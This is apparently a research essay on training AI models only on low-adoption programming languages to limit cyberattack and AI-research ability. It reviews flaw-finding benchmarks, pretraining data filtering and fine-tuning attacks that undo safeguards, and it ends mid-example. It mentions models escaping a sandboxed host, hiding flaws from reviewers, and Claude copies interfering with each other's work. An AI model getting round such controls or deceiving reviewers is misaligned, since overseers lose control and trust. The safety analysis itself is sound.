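A model must be able to read a programming language to find flaws in source code written in it. Several recent studies measured how well models find flaws in different mainstream languages. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten small or inexpensive models the source files containing 95 publicly known flaws and counted how many each model found in four passes. CWE-bench is harder because agents must find and repair flaws that researchers planted in 250 real projects, without knowing what the flaws are or where they are.

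*CVE-Factory* (2026) also measures repair, but of publicly known flaws. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) asks models whether a function contains a flaw, and *VEX-Bench* (2026) asks agents whether a known flaw in a library actually endangers a project that uses it. These are examples of how far scores differ between languages:

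| Task | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Find a known flaw again (median model) | JavaScript 81% | C 31% |
| Find and repair planted flaws (best agent in each language) | C and C++ 75.0% | Python 58.6% |
| Repair known flaws | JavaScript 31.4% | C 23.4% |
| Judge whether a function has a flaw (best model, accuracy) | Go 81% | Python 66% |
| Judge whether a library's flaw affects a project (average F1) | Go 81% | Python 71% |

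The amount of training data doesn't explain these differences. Python has more public code than almost any other language, yet it scores lower in three of the five rows. C is the hardest language in HoF-Bench, but in CWE-bench the best score for C and C++ is well above the best for Python.

The software itself seems to matter more than the language. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the C flaws were hard to find because the evidence for them was spread across many parts of large programs, whereas in the JavaScript and PHP projects it was usually in the files the models had been given. *CVE-Factory* found that most of the differences in repair rates between languages came from the kinds of flaw in each language's tasks. Those kinds alone predict a repair rate of 28.9% in JavaScript and 23.7% in C, close to the actual rates. The two studies disagree on how much the language matters when the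 kind of flaw is the same. In HoF-Bench, an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript flaw involving permissions or logins, compared with 3.0 for each such flaw in C.

All of these languages are mainstream, so the scores don't show how much a model would lose if it had never read C. A result in *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) is somewhat more relevant. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to reason about flaws in Python, C and C++, and it also became good at finding flaws in Java. They argue that many flaws follow the same logic in every language, but the model had almost certainly read a lot of Java in pretraining. The result suggests that a restricted model that learned about flaws in Racket could apply that knowledge to C as soon as it could read C. Nobody has tested how soon it could do so.

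The choice of low-adoption language could affect how a model learns about software flaws. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) explains that C++ programmers have to manage memory and object lifetimes, while Python manages memory automatically and is more prone to logic errors and mistakes in handling untrusted input. Many of the faults that led Sumner to leave Zig came from using memory after the program had released it, which ordinary Racket code can't do. A model trained on Racket would therefore learn about this kind of flaw only from English descriptions, but one trained on Nim or Zig could learn about it from code. A developer worried about attacks on C software should prefer a language with automatic memory management.

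### Shells and machine-learning software

Current agents do much of their work through a command shell, a program that runs typed commands. An agent that knows the shell well enough to work this way can also do a lot of damage with it. The agents in CWE-bench inspect projects, run commands and edit files. Early in the Bun project, copies of Claude sharing a folder ran commands that interfered with each other's unsaved work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands.

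Shell scripts are abundant, so under the proposal the developer would have to remove them from the training data along with Python. The restricted model could still list files, delete them and start other programs from Racket, whose standard library has functions for all of this. But it would not know the hundreds of small programs that people run through the shell, or the options each one takes. Most of these programs print instructions on request, so the model would be slow and clumsy at first and would improve with practice. Withholding shell access altogether would protect better, and a developer can do that with any model.

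Machine-learning software is a better case for the proposal. Most of it is in Python, and a developer's training programs are large, change constantly, and depend on many libraries. To edit them, a model has to read Python and predict what its changes will do. Being able to call Python from MoonBit wouldn't help much, because this runs existing functions without showing how they work. It is also laborious. Calling Python's `sleep` function takes one line in Python but about a dozen in MoonBit's example, mostly to convert values and handle errors.

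A restricted model could instead write its own training program in a low-adoption language and call the fast numerical libraries from there. It would not need to edit Python, but it would have to rebuild a lot of software that Python users already have. The developer could also undo this protection by translating its own programs into Racket so that the restricted model could work on them. Bun shows that this is possible for a project of half a million lines.

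### Which concerns the restriction would touch

**Cyberattack.** The restriction would make it harder for a model to find new flaws by reading source code and to take control of unfamiliar systems through a shell. It would do less against attacks that use flaws already described in English, and almost nothing against those that trick a person into giving away a password. Finding flaws also doesn't require outstanding programming ability. The best of the inexpensive models in HoF-Bench found 65 of the 95 flaws, although with the relevant files already identified. A model trained on scarce code would still probably program too poorly to do this well. A model trained on translated code would be held back only until it learned to read the target's language.

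Ignorance of Python would probably matter most in automated AI research, because much of that work consists of changing Python programs and running them again. The model could still suggest experiments and interpret their results in English, and a human or another model could write the code. The restriction would make it harder for one model to improve AI systems by itself, but would do little to stop a group of models that included one that could write Python.

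**Biological misuse.** A model can explain in English how to obtain or handle a pathogen without knowing any programming language. The restriction would affect only the computational part of the work, such as running software that designs proteins or analyses genetic sequences. The effect on that part would depend on which language the developer chooses. R is a low-resource language, but many biologists use it, so a model restricted to R would still know one of the field's main tools.

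Persuading people takes ordinary language, which restricting a model's programming languages doesn't affect. The restriction might make it harder for a model to build software that manages thousands of false accounts, but anyone running a persuasion campaign can use existing software. Variengien's Sumerian proposal would limit persuasion more.

This comparison is based on reasoning about what each activity requires, not on experiments. A developer worried mainly about biology or persuasion would reduce those risks more by removing the relevant subjects from the training data than by changing the programming language.

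### Languages that limit their programs

In some languages, a program can't open files or use the network unless something outside it provides functions for doing so. According to Gleam's guide for users of Elm, a language for web pages, Elm programmers can't define their own calls to JavaScript and have to exchange all data with it through channels called ports. Nim programs compiled to JavaScript lack file management and operations specific to an operating system. According to MoonBit's manual, a MoonBit program compiled to WebAssembly needs a function from its host even to print a line of text.

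Training the restricted model on such a language doesn't limit what the model knows, because the language's limits apply only to programs written in it. A model trained on Elm can still learn from English text how files and networks work, and if someone gives it a Racket manual and a Racket interpreter, the programs it writes in Racket won't have Elm's limits. The limits also depend on how a program is compiled and what its host allows. The same MoonBit program can read files if the host provides a function for doing so, or if someone compiles it to C instead of WebAssembly.

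So a developer can get this protection with an ordinary model by accepting only programs that compile to WebAssembly and running them in a host that gives them no access to files or the network. This works whatever the model knows, as long as the host has no flaws and the model has no other way to run code. Training on a low-adoption language could then serve as a second barrier, because these hosts are usually written in C++ or Rust, and a model that can't read those languages would find it harder to spot a flaw that lets its programs escape.

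## How well does removing training data limit what a model can do?

Removing a subject from a model's training data can leave the model with little knowledge of it, and further training restores that knowledge more slowly than it undoes other safeguards. The model can still use the same information if someone puts it in the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from biology and medicine. A mainstream programming language is probably easier to relearn than either subject and harder to remove completely, so removing one would give less protection than this evidence suggests.

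### Data filtering and other ways to limit a model

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) divides capability control into three levels. At the data level, the developer chooses what the model learns from. At the learning level, the developer changes the model's weights or internal activity, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests. At the system level, the developer puts limits around the finished model, such as a program that blocks dangerous outputs or a host that gives the model's code no access to files.

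Developers can control what a model is trained on by filtering a large collection of data, assembling a small one by hand, or generating synthetic data. The translated version of the proposal would combine filtering with synthetic data.

Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish suppressing an ability from removing it. A suppressed ability is still present in the weights, and fine-tuning or a clever prompt can bring it back. Refusal training mostly suppresses abilities, while filtering is meant to prevent them from forming. They consider filtering the most robust defence for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify these models and switch off any system-level limits.

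Filtering only works if the developer finds nearly all the data that teaches the ability. If the ability turns up anyway, the developer has to adjust the data and train again, which is expensive. The model might also infer the missing knowledge from what it still has. This is a bigger problem for programming languages than for most subjects, because a capable programmer can work out a good deal about Python from Racket and trial and error, whereas nobody can infer the symptoms of a disease from general principles.

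### How a filter is built

The developer first defines what to remove, and the boundary is partly arbitrary. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which removed medical content, counted virology and neurology as medicine but not psychiatry, epidemiology or pregnancy care. The developer then labels some examples, trains a classifier on them, and chooses a threshold score above which content is removed. The developer then runs the classifier over the whole corpus and trains a new model on what remains.

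A simple keyword search can do some of the filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove biothreat proxy knowledge, their term for information that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on biothreat proxy topics. They kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which meant about 92% of documents needed no further check. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents could then examine the rest and keep the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

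A classifier's *recall* is the share of unwanted documents that it catches, and its *precision* is the share of the documents it flags that are unwanted. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier has 98% recall and 44% precision. Suppose 400 of 10,000 documents are hazardous. The classifier would catch 392 of them and miss 8, but it would flag 891 documents in total, so 499 harmless ones would be discarded too. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch some of the remaining 8 but discard more harmless documents.

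According to *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), keyword filters more easily remove specific facts or events, while classifiers can also remove abstract concepts and viewpoints. Simple filters should easily remove a programming language, at least when it fills whole files, because it has fixed keywords and a strict grammar.

### Removing dangerous biology

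O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They left one dataset unfiltered. A strong filter used only the keyword list and removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A weaker filter worked the same way in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

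The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. A model can score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. A second version, with 1,076 questions, didn't present the choices side by side, and the researchers checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

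On this second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes dangerous material. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology in the filtered models.

The filtered models substantially resisted attempts to undo the filtering, even after the researchers fine-tuned them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the fine-tuning text was Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons, whereas the same text didn't change the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

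O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a large attack. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone able to run it could cheaply run it for longer. They expect the shortage of good training text to be a bigger obstacle than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and text about real weapons would be harder to get than the fairly harmless material they used.

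Filtering limited the models much less when the prompt contained the relevant information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking could prevent this, and models with both safeguards were the most resistant overall, but no model resisted fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, says online retrieval tools limit what any training-time safeguard can guarantee.

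O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn later. It didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the fake documents familiarised the models with biological language and so made the answers easier to guess. A developer who tried to confuse a restricted model with deliberately wrong Python might run into the same problem, since wrong Python still contains a lot of correct Python.

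Filtering seems to work better against some things than others. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a training method that includes filtering out harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues attacked versions of a filtered model from that project and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. They tentatively suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not against tendencies such as producing toxic text, which a model can pick up from almost anything.

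Python fits this explanation only in part. The names and arguments of library functions are precise knowledge that a model is unlikely to guess. But Python code makes up a large part of the training data, and general programming skill isn't specific to Python.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards whole pages, which is wasteful when a page about the economy contains two sentences about a vaccine. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of the documents in their web corpus contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half the tokens in those were medical.

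They therefore filtered individual tokens. To get labelled examples, they used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. They picked out 600 related to medicine and marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them. They also marked neighbouring tokens that activated a medical feature more weakly, to capture whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier that needed little compute on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

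The researchers treated flagged tokens in two ways. With *loss masking*, the model still reads the token as context but isn't trained to predict it. With *removal*, a placeholder replaces the token, so the model can't read it either. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tested them on medicine, which they wanted to remove, and on biology and other subjects, which they wanted to keep.

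The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A model trained with loss masking gave "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media" as the causes of botulism in adults. Token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

#### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

To compare models of different sizes, Rathi and Radford asked how much computing power the filtering had in effect wasted. Let C_f be the computing power used to train a filtered model, and let C_b be the amount with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss on medical text. Then

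slowdown = C_f / C_b

Suppose training the filtered model takes 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations and its medical loss is 3.0. If an unfiltered model reaches the same loss after 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, the slowdown is the ratio of the two, 7,000. (The paper's appendix gives the inverse ratio, 1/7,000.) For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

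The number is so large partly because loss falls very slowly as computing power increases. If the unfiltered model's loss is proportional to C^(−α), the formula becomes

slowdown = (L_f / L_b)^(1/α)

where L_f and L_b are the losses of the filtered and unfiltered models after the same amount of training. With an exponent of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, a medical loss 56% higher gives a slowdown of 7,000, and a loss 19% higher gives a slowdown of 30. So the ratio is useful for comparing filters but exaggerates how far apart two models are in practice.

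An attacker also wouldn't necessarily need 7,000 times as much computing power to teach the model medicine. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until they caught up with an unfiltered model. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as one protected by *unlearning*, a method meant to erase knowledge after training. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as much, and the one trained with document filtering 1.5 times. As models grew, undoing any of these safeguards took less fine-tuning relative to the computing power spent on pretraining.

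Filtering quickly became less effective as labeling errors increased, with the steepest drop at low error rates. Filtering that started 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start, so a developer couldn't save money by taking a half-trained ordinary model and withholding Python from then on.

Token removal also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions, although researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject would be hard to train this way. The model with token removal learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, and it didn't start refusing ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell words it was trained on from words it wasn't. If that holds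 for code, a developer could probably train a restricted model to refuse requests for Python as a second safeguard, although fine-tuning might undo that training.

All these models are small, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A much larger model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few in the prompt.

### What AI companies filter

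Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering their pretraining data for safety. O'Brien and colleagues looked at such statements in 2025 and found none that explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, by what method, or how well the filtering had worked.

The most informative account from a company describes an experiment, not a released product. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, then pretrained new models on the rest. They report that filtering reduced the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by 33%. A third-party summary gives the raw scores as 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. If guessing scores 25%, as it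 would with four possible answers, the advantage fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. That is a modest effect, and the unfiltered model wasn't very good at the test to begin with.

More recent filtering isn't necessarily more ambitious. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developers filtered out sexual content and unnecessary or sensitive personal data, and removed duplicates to reduce memorisation. It leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future work.

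None of these accounts describes removing a programming language. Anthropic's experiment was meant to preserve programming ability, and according to the summary, scores on code held steady. Researchers also do not seem to have published an experiment in which they removed material on hacking from pretraining data and measured what the model could no longer do.

### Removing a human language

Shilov and colleagues removed a natural language, Spanish, rather than a programming language. They used a Claude model to translate TinyStories, a collection of very simple English stories, into Spanish, and trained models with 64 million parameters on both versions, 1.2 billion tokens in total. They wanted a model that could predict English well and Spanish badly.

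The researchers compared data filtering with their own method, which keeps the unwanted data but sets aside a small part of the network to learn from it. In this case, that part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. Training on text labelled as Spanish changes only this part, and the researchers set its weights to zero after training. Unlabelled Spanish text can change the whole network, but in practice it still mostly affects the part that will be deleted.

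The researchers then left some of the Spanish unlabelled, as a faulty classifier would. With filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly after only a few unlabelled stories. It improved more slowly with the reserved part, but the model's English was somewhat worse than with filtering.

This is the closest published test of removing a notation while keeping what it expresses, because every story existed in both languages. A filtered model had already learned from the English versions what such stories are about and how they tend to go, so it only had to learn from a few Spanish stories how to express this in Spanish. This may be one reason a small amount of leaked Spanish undermined the filtering so much. A restricted model trained on translated code would be in a similar position if it were exposed to some of the original Python.

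The experiment is very small, and it measures only how well the models predict children's stories. But larger models have also learned some of a language from stray text in their training data. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained on English web pages. Some of those pages contained short pieces of French, such as a quoted saying, and this was enough for researchers to get basic French out of the model. Athiwaratkun and colleagues' Python models probably learned some Java in the same way.

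Reserving part of the network is worth considering for the proposal because it copes better with leaks than filtering does. A developer could label all the Python, confine its influence to the reserved part, and delete that part after training. But nobody knows where the general programming skill learned from Python would end up. If it went into the reserved part, the developer would delete it along with the syntax. If it spread to the rest of the network, the finished model would lose Python but still be good at programming, which is roughly what the translated version of the proposal aims for anyway.

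### Comparing a language filter with a topic filter

The biology and medicine experiments removed the subject itself, whereas the proposal would remove one way of writing programs and leave another. The medical equivalent would be a model trained on all of medicine in Finnish and none in English. It would do badly on a test of English medical text and might show an enormous slowdown, but it could still explain how to treat pneumonia. A high loss on Python would be similarly uninformative about a restricted model's programming skill.

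The two kinds of filter also differ in how precise they are, how much harm a leak does, and how easily a model relearns what is missing.

#### Precision

A language filter should be more precise than a topic filter. A program can normally check whether a file is written in Python, but deciding whether a paper on virus transmission is dangerous takes judgement, and experts may disagree.

Short pieces of code are harder to filter. The line `total = price * count` is correct in Python, Julia, R, Ruby and Lua, so if the restricted model's language is Julia, the filter has to let such lines through. In Racket, the line would be `(define total (* price count))`, which is easy to tell apart from Python. Nim would be a poor choice in this respect because it uses indentation and looks a lot like Python. Textbook pseudocode often resembles Python as well.

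Some English sentences contain hardly any code but still teach something about Python. For example, "Python's `range` stops one short of its upper limit" explains a detail that programmers often get wrong. A filter that selects text only by language would keep such sentences. To remove them, the developer would have to treat Python as a topic, which would raise the same arguments about where the topic ends that arise in biology.

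Token filtering suits web pages that mix prose and code. The developer could filter out the code in a forum answer and keep the explanation, instead of losing the whole page. Removing the code tokens would be safer than masking their loss, because masked Python would stay in the model's context and the model might learn something from it.

#### Leakage

Leakage is a bigger problem for a language filter because there is so much mainstream code. A filter with the biology classifier's 98% recall would miss 300 to 400 million of the 15 to 20 billion Python tokens in StarCoder's training data. That is at least twice all the Scheme and Racket in the same dataset, so a model meant to know only Racket could be trained on more Python than Racket. Even with 99.9% recall, 15 to 20 million Python tokens would remain, which is more than all the MoonBit code and documentation that Giagnorio and colleagues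 could find.

A filter could do better than this on whole files, but nobody knows what share of the code in web pages and manuals it would miss. Leaks would also matter more for some parts of Python than for others. Nearly all Python code uses the same basic grammar, so a model would learn most of it from a small random sample. Library functions are more like facts about diseases, because each appears in a limited number of places and a model can't work out one from another. A leaky filter might therefore leave a model that writes correct Python loops but doesn't know how to use most Python libraries.

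#### Relearning

Shilov and colleagues provide the clearest figures on how much text it takes to reverse a safeguard. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, tried to remove biology in several ways, and then fine-tuned the models on biology until they matched an unprotected one:

| Safeguard | Biology text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
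| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to a reserved part of the network | 92 million tokens |

Filtering was much harder to reverse than unlearning, and removing three neighbouring subjects as well made little further difference.

A mainstream language would probably be easier to restore. Giagnorio and colleagues trained Qwen on 13.7 million tokens of MoonBit, repeated several times, and the share of hard tasks it solved rose from almost none to about a third. The comparison is loose because Qwen is over a hundred times as large as the Wikipedia models, already knew many programming languages, and was still far from fluent in MoonBit. But it suggests that a model that can already program needs relatively little text to start using a new language. A restricted model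 trained only on natural Racket code would presumably need more text.

O'Brien and colleagues rely on a shortage of training text in biology, but Python has no such shortage. An attacker has to find or write specialised documents to restore a model's knowledge of biological weapons. To restore its knowledge of Python, they can download StarCoder's dataset, whose Python portion is at least 50 times as large as the biology text used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that making an attack harder is worthwhile even if a determined attacker can still succeed, because most attackers have limited resources. That is a good argument for filtering biology text, but withholding Python would add little difficulty for anyone who can already fine-tune a model.

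If the developer keeps the weights private, the model has to learn Python from its prompt and from practice, and the comparison with biology is less one-sided. The biology questions were easy to answer from an abstract because each answer was a single fact in the abstract. A manual helped Qwen much less because a program requires many facts at once. For a model that can only read, ignorance of a programming language may therefore be more durable than ignorance of biology.

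A model that can run code can learn from error messages as well as from its training data. But a model with a mistaken idea about a virus can't test it by running code, and somebody would have to do a laboratory experiment.

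## What would the restriction cost?

The restriction would mainly make a model less useful, because it couldn't work on the software that most customers already have. People would also find its programs harder to check. Its mathematics and general reasoning would probably suffer less, although developers have long suspected that training on code improves both.

### Whether code helps with anything besides programming

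Developers include code in the training data even for models that aren't meant for programming. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that code made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. If code teaches a model to reason, removing most of it would make the model worse even for people who never use it for programming.

The early evidence that training on code improves reasoning was weak. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code with two models trained only on text. The code-trained model did better on most reasoning tasks, even against a text-only model five times its size. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, point out that the code-trained model was trained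 on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models on about 26.5 billion, so the extra data could explain the difference.

Aryabumi and colleagues trained two models with 470 million parameters on 400 billion tokens each. One was trained on text. The other was trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then 200 billion of mostly text, and it scored 8.8% higher in relative terms on reasoning tasks in English.

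Petty and colleagues found that adding code to the training data made models with 374 million parameters better at arithmetic and at translating English sentences into logical notation. But the models got worse at some tasks that depend on grammar or general knowledge, even when the amount of English text stayed the same.

The most informative recent experiment is by Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They removed code files from a large training corpus and filled the gap with more of everything else, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. These are the scores, in percent, of their models with 1 and 5 billion parameters:

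| Test | 1B with code | 1B without | 5B with code | 5B without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex problems in Python | 24.4 | 2.4 | 48.8 | 25.0 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 27.0 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 22.8 | 25.6 | 38.0 | 45.4 |
| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 4.2 | 0.6 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 33.9 | 39.5 | 52.0 | 53.8 |

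Programming scores fell sharply, while most other scores stayed about the same or rose. Zhao and colleagues also argue that code competes with mathematics for the training budget, but this claim is less well supported. Including code cut the olympiad score by 47% in their main model but raised it in all four of the other models they trained.

Their result may also understate what a restricted model would lose. They removed only standalone code and kept pages that mix code with explanation, such as a worked finance problem with a few lines of Python. They think this mixed material accounts for much of the benefit that earlier studies credited to code. The proposal would remove the Python from those pages too, leaving gaps in the explanations. A developer could fill the gaps with Racket translations, but nobody has tested whether that preserves the benefit. The mixed pages are also the most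 likely reason the 5-billion-parameter model still solved a quarter of the Python problems after training without any code files.

Other recent results are less conclusive. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) varied the share of code in the training data between 25% and 45%. With more code, 1-billion-parameter models did worse on questions about the physical world and somewhat better on questions about social situations. According to the paper, however, small-scale results may not hold for larger models.

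*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned 14 base models on text, on code, or on half of each. A version trained on at least some code did best on 64% of the language tasks and 86% of the tasks in mathematics and understanding code. The 64% is weak evidence that code helps with language tasks, because two of the three fine-tuned versions included code in their training. If fine-tuning always helped and code made no difference, one of those two would do best about 67% of the time.

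Training on code may also help models use tools. To search the web or query a database, a model usually has to write a short request full of braces, colons and quotation marks. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) suggests that small models trained on a lot of code are better at this because those characters are common in code and rare in prose. A restricted model wouldn't necessarily lose this ability. Such requests are usually written in JSON, which is a data format, not a programming language, so the developer could leave it in the training data.

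### Whether Racket could do the same job

If models benefit from the structure of code and not from Python in particular, a low-adoption language might work just as well. The closest evidence comes from experiments that train a model first on an artificial language and then on ordinary text.

A typical artificial language consists only of brackets. In a *Dyck language*, every opening bracket has a matching closing one and pairs must nest, as in `([]{})`. In a *shuffled* Dyck language, the pairs may cross, as in `([)]`. To predict the next symbol, the model has to track which brackets are still open, much as a reader of English has to remember the subject of a long sentence until they reach the verb.

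Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) found in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* that a model with 1 billion parameters needed 33% fewer training tokens to reach the same loss on English if it was first trained on a shuffled Dyck language, a formal language made of brackets. Random strings made a smaller model worse, so the structure evidently mattered. Too much of the bracket language also did harm, and the best amount for the smaller model was about 30 million tokens.

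In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models briefly on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates. The models then reached their usual loss with 55% of the normal amount of English text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. One model with 124 million parameters later solved a few Python problems, while an identical model without the initial training solved none in up to 80 attempts.

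These gains aren't reliable, though. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the bracket experiment in six human languages and ran every set-up three times with different random starting points. With the smallest models, all three runs gained in 20 of the 48 set-ups and all three lost in 6. In the other 22, the result depended on the run. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight set-ups.

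Racket would be a reasonable source of this kind of structure, since Racket programs consist largely of nested brackets. The Racket and Scheme in StarCoder's data come to about five times the amount that worked best in Hu and colleagues' experiment. But all these models were small and trained on little text. A model trained on trillions of tokens of English may learn to track nested structure anyway, in which case Racket would add little.

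Abstract structure also seems to work better as a supplement than as a replacement. In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, Rubin (2026) trained small models on 70% ordinary Python and filled the remaining 30% with programming exercises, abstract tasks such as searching and planning, or a mixture of the two. After identical fine-tuning, he counted how many of the Codex problems each model solved at least once in 20 attempts. The model with only abstract tasks in that 30% solved 15.9%, slightly fewer than one trained on Python alone. The model with only exercises solved 19.5%, and the model with the best mixture, a quarter of which was abstract tasks, solved 22.6%. The comparison favours the exercises because Rubin used the same ones for fine-tuning.

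A developer has other ways to make up for missing code. Aryabumi and colleagues found that models reasoned better after training on a synthetic set of verified Python problems than on code collected from the web. The synthetic set had only 3.2 billion tokens, about ten times the amount of OCaml in StarCoder's data, so a developer could plausibly produce as much in OCaml or Racket. When Zhao and colleagues replaced some of their mathematical text with more carefully structured solutions, mathematics scores rose by an average of 17.56% in relative terms and programming scores barely changed. The restriction would therefore probably weaken a model's general reasoning only slightly, at least at the sizes tested so far.

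### Work the model couldn't do

Most paid programming work involves existing software, and very little of that software is in Racket or Gleam. A company that wants a fault fixed in its Java payment system has no use for a model that can't read Java. AI developers are in the same position. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026. The figure is self-reported, and a share of merged code doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did, but it still shows how much a developer would give up by using only a restricted model.

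New projects are more promising, since the customer can choose the language. But the customer then needs staff who can maintain a Racket program, and there may be no Racket library for the service the program has to connect to. Even a new program is rarely written in one language. A website written in Racket still needs HTML for its pages and usually SQL, a language for querying databases. The developer could allow both, but HTML files often contain JavaScript, so the filter would have to check their contents.

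Customers could also translate their software into Racket, let the model work on it, and translate it back. At the price of the Bun conversion, translating a 100,000-line program would cost $31,000 each way, and each translation could introduce new faults. Anyone with a model good enough to translate the code would ask that model to make the change directly.

### Who could check its programs

A developer who doesn't fully trust a model will want people to read the code it writes. Mark Seemann argues in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) that programmers who intend to review generated code should choose a language they know. Few people can read Idris, Gleam or MoonBit. A reviewer inexperienced in the language can miss ordinary mistakes, and would be even more likely to miss a flaw that the model had hidden on purpose.

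Automatic tools for finding security flaws would probably help less as well, because the companies that make them have little reason to support a language with few users. The developer could ask an ordinary model to review the code. Current models can probably read Racket well enough, but the developer would then be relying on a second AI system to check the first.

There is a good reply to this, which is that some low-adoption languages let the compiler do part of the reviewer's work. Take this Gleam function, which decides whether someone may enter a building:

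```gleam
pub type Pass {
  Valid
  Expired
  Revoked
}

pub fn may_enter(pass: Pass) -> Bool {
  case pass {
    Valid -> True
    Revoked -> False
  }
}
```

The compiler rejects it because it doesn't handle an expired pass. In Python, a similar omission could go unnoticed until someone presented an expired pass. Idris can also check a proof that a program has some property, such as always returning a sorted list. The reviewer then only has to read the statement of the property, which may be much shorter than the program.

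Seemann thinks a language for AI-written code should have as many of these safeguards as possible, even ones that human programmers find inconvenient. No compiler can detect whether the programmer misunderstood the task, so he also rejects the joke that a Haskell program that compiles probably works. If the model adds the line `Expired -> True` to the function above, the program compiles and lets in everyone with an expired pass.

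Strict type checking is a reason to choose Gleam or Idris over Racket, which by default does this only while the program runs. It's a weaker reason to restrict the model, because a developer can ask an ordinary model to write Idris and get the same checks.

### Whether its code would be insecure

The main objection to removing security knowledge from training data is that the model would write insecure code. A serious flaw in a program on the internet could let criminals take over the computer that runs it. Ideally the model would warn users to get the code checked elsewhere, but critics doubt that users would listen.

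Defenders of the restriction reply that writing safe code and attacking software require largely different knowledge. A programmer needs to know about common mistakes and how to avoid them, but not how attackers get past an operating system's built-in protections, because the compiler and the operating system apply those protections automatically. A filter could therefore remove material about getting past the protections and keep material about avoiding mistakes.

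The objection mostly misses the language restriction, which leaves English explanations of security in the training data. Much of their advice applies in any language. For example, here are two ways for a Racket program to look up a customer's orders in a PostgreSQL database:

```racket
(query-rows db
  (string-append "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" name "'"))

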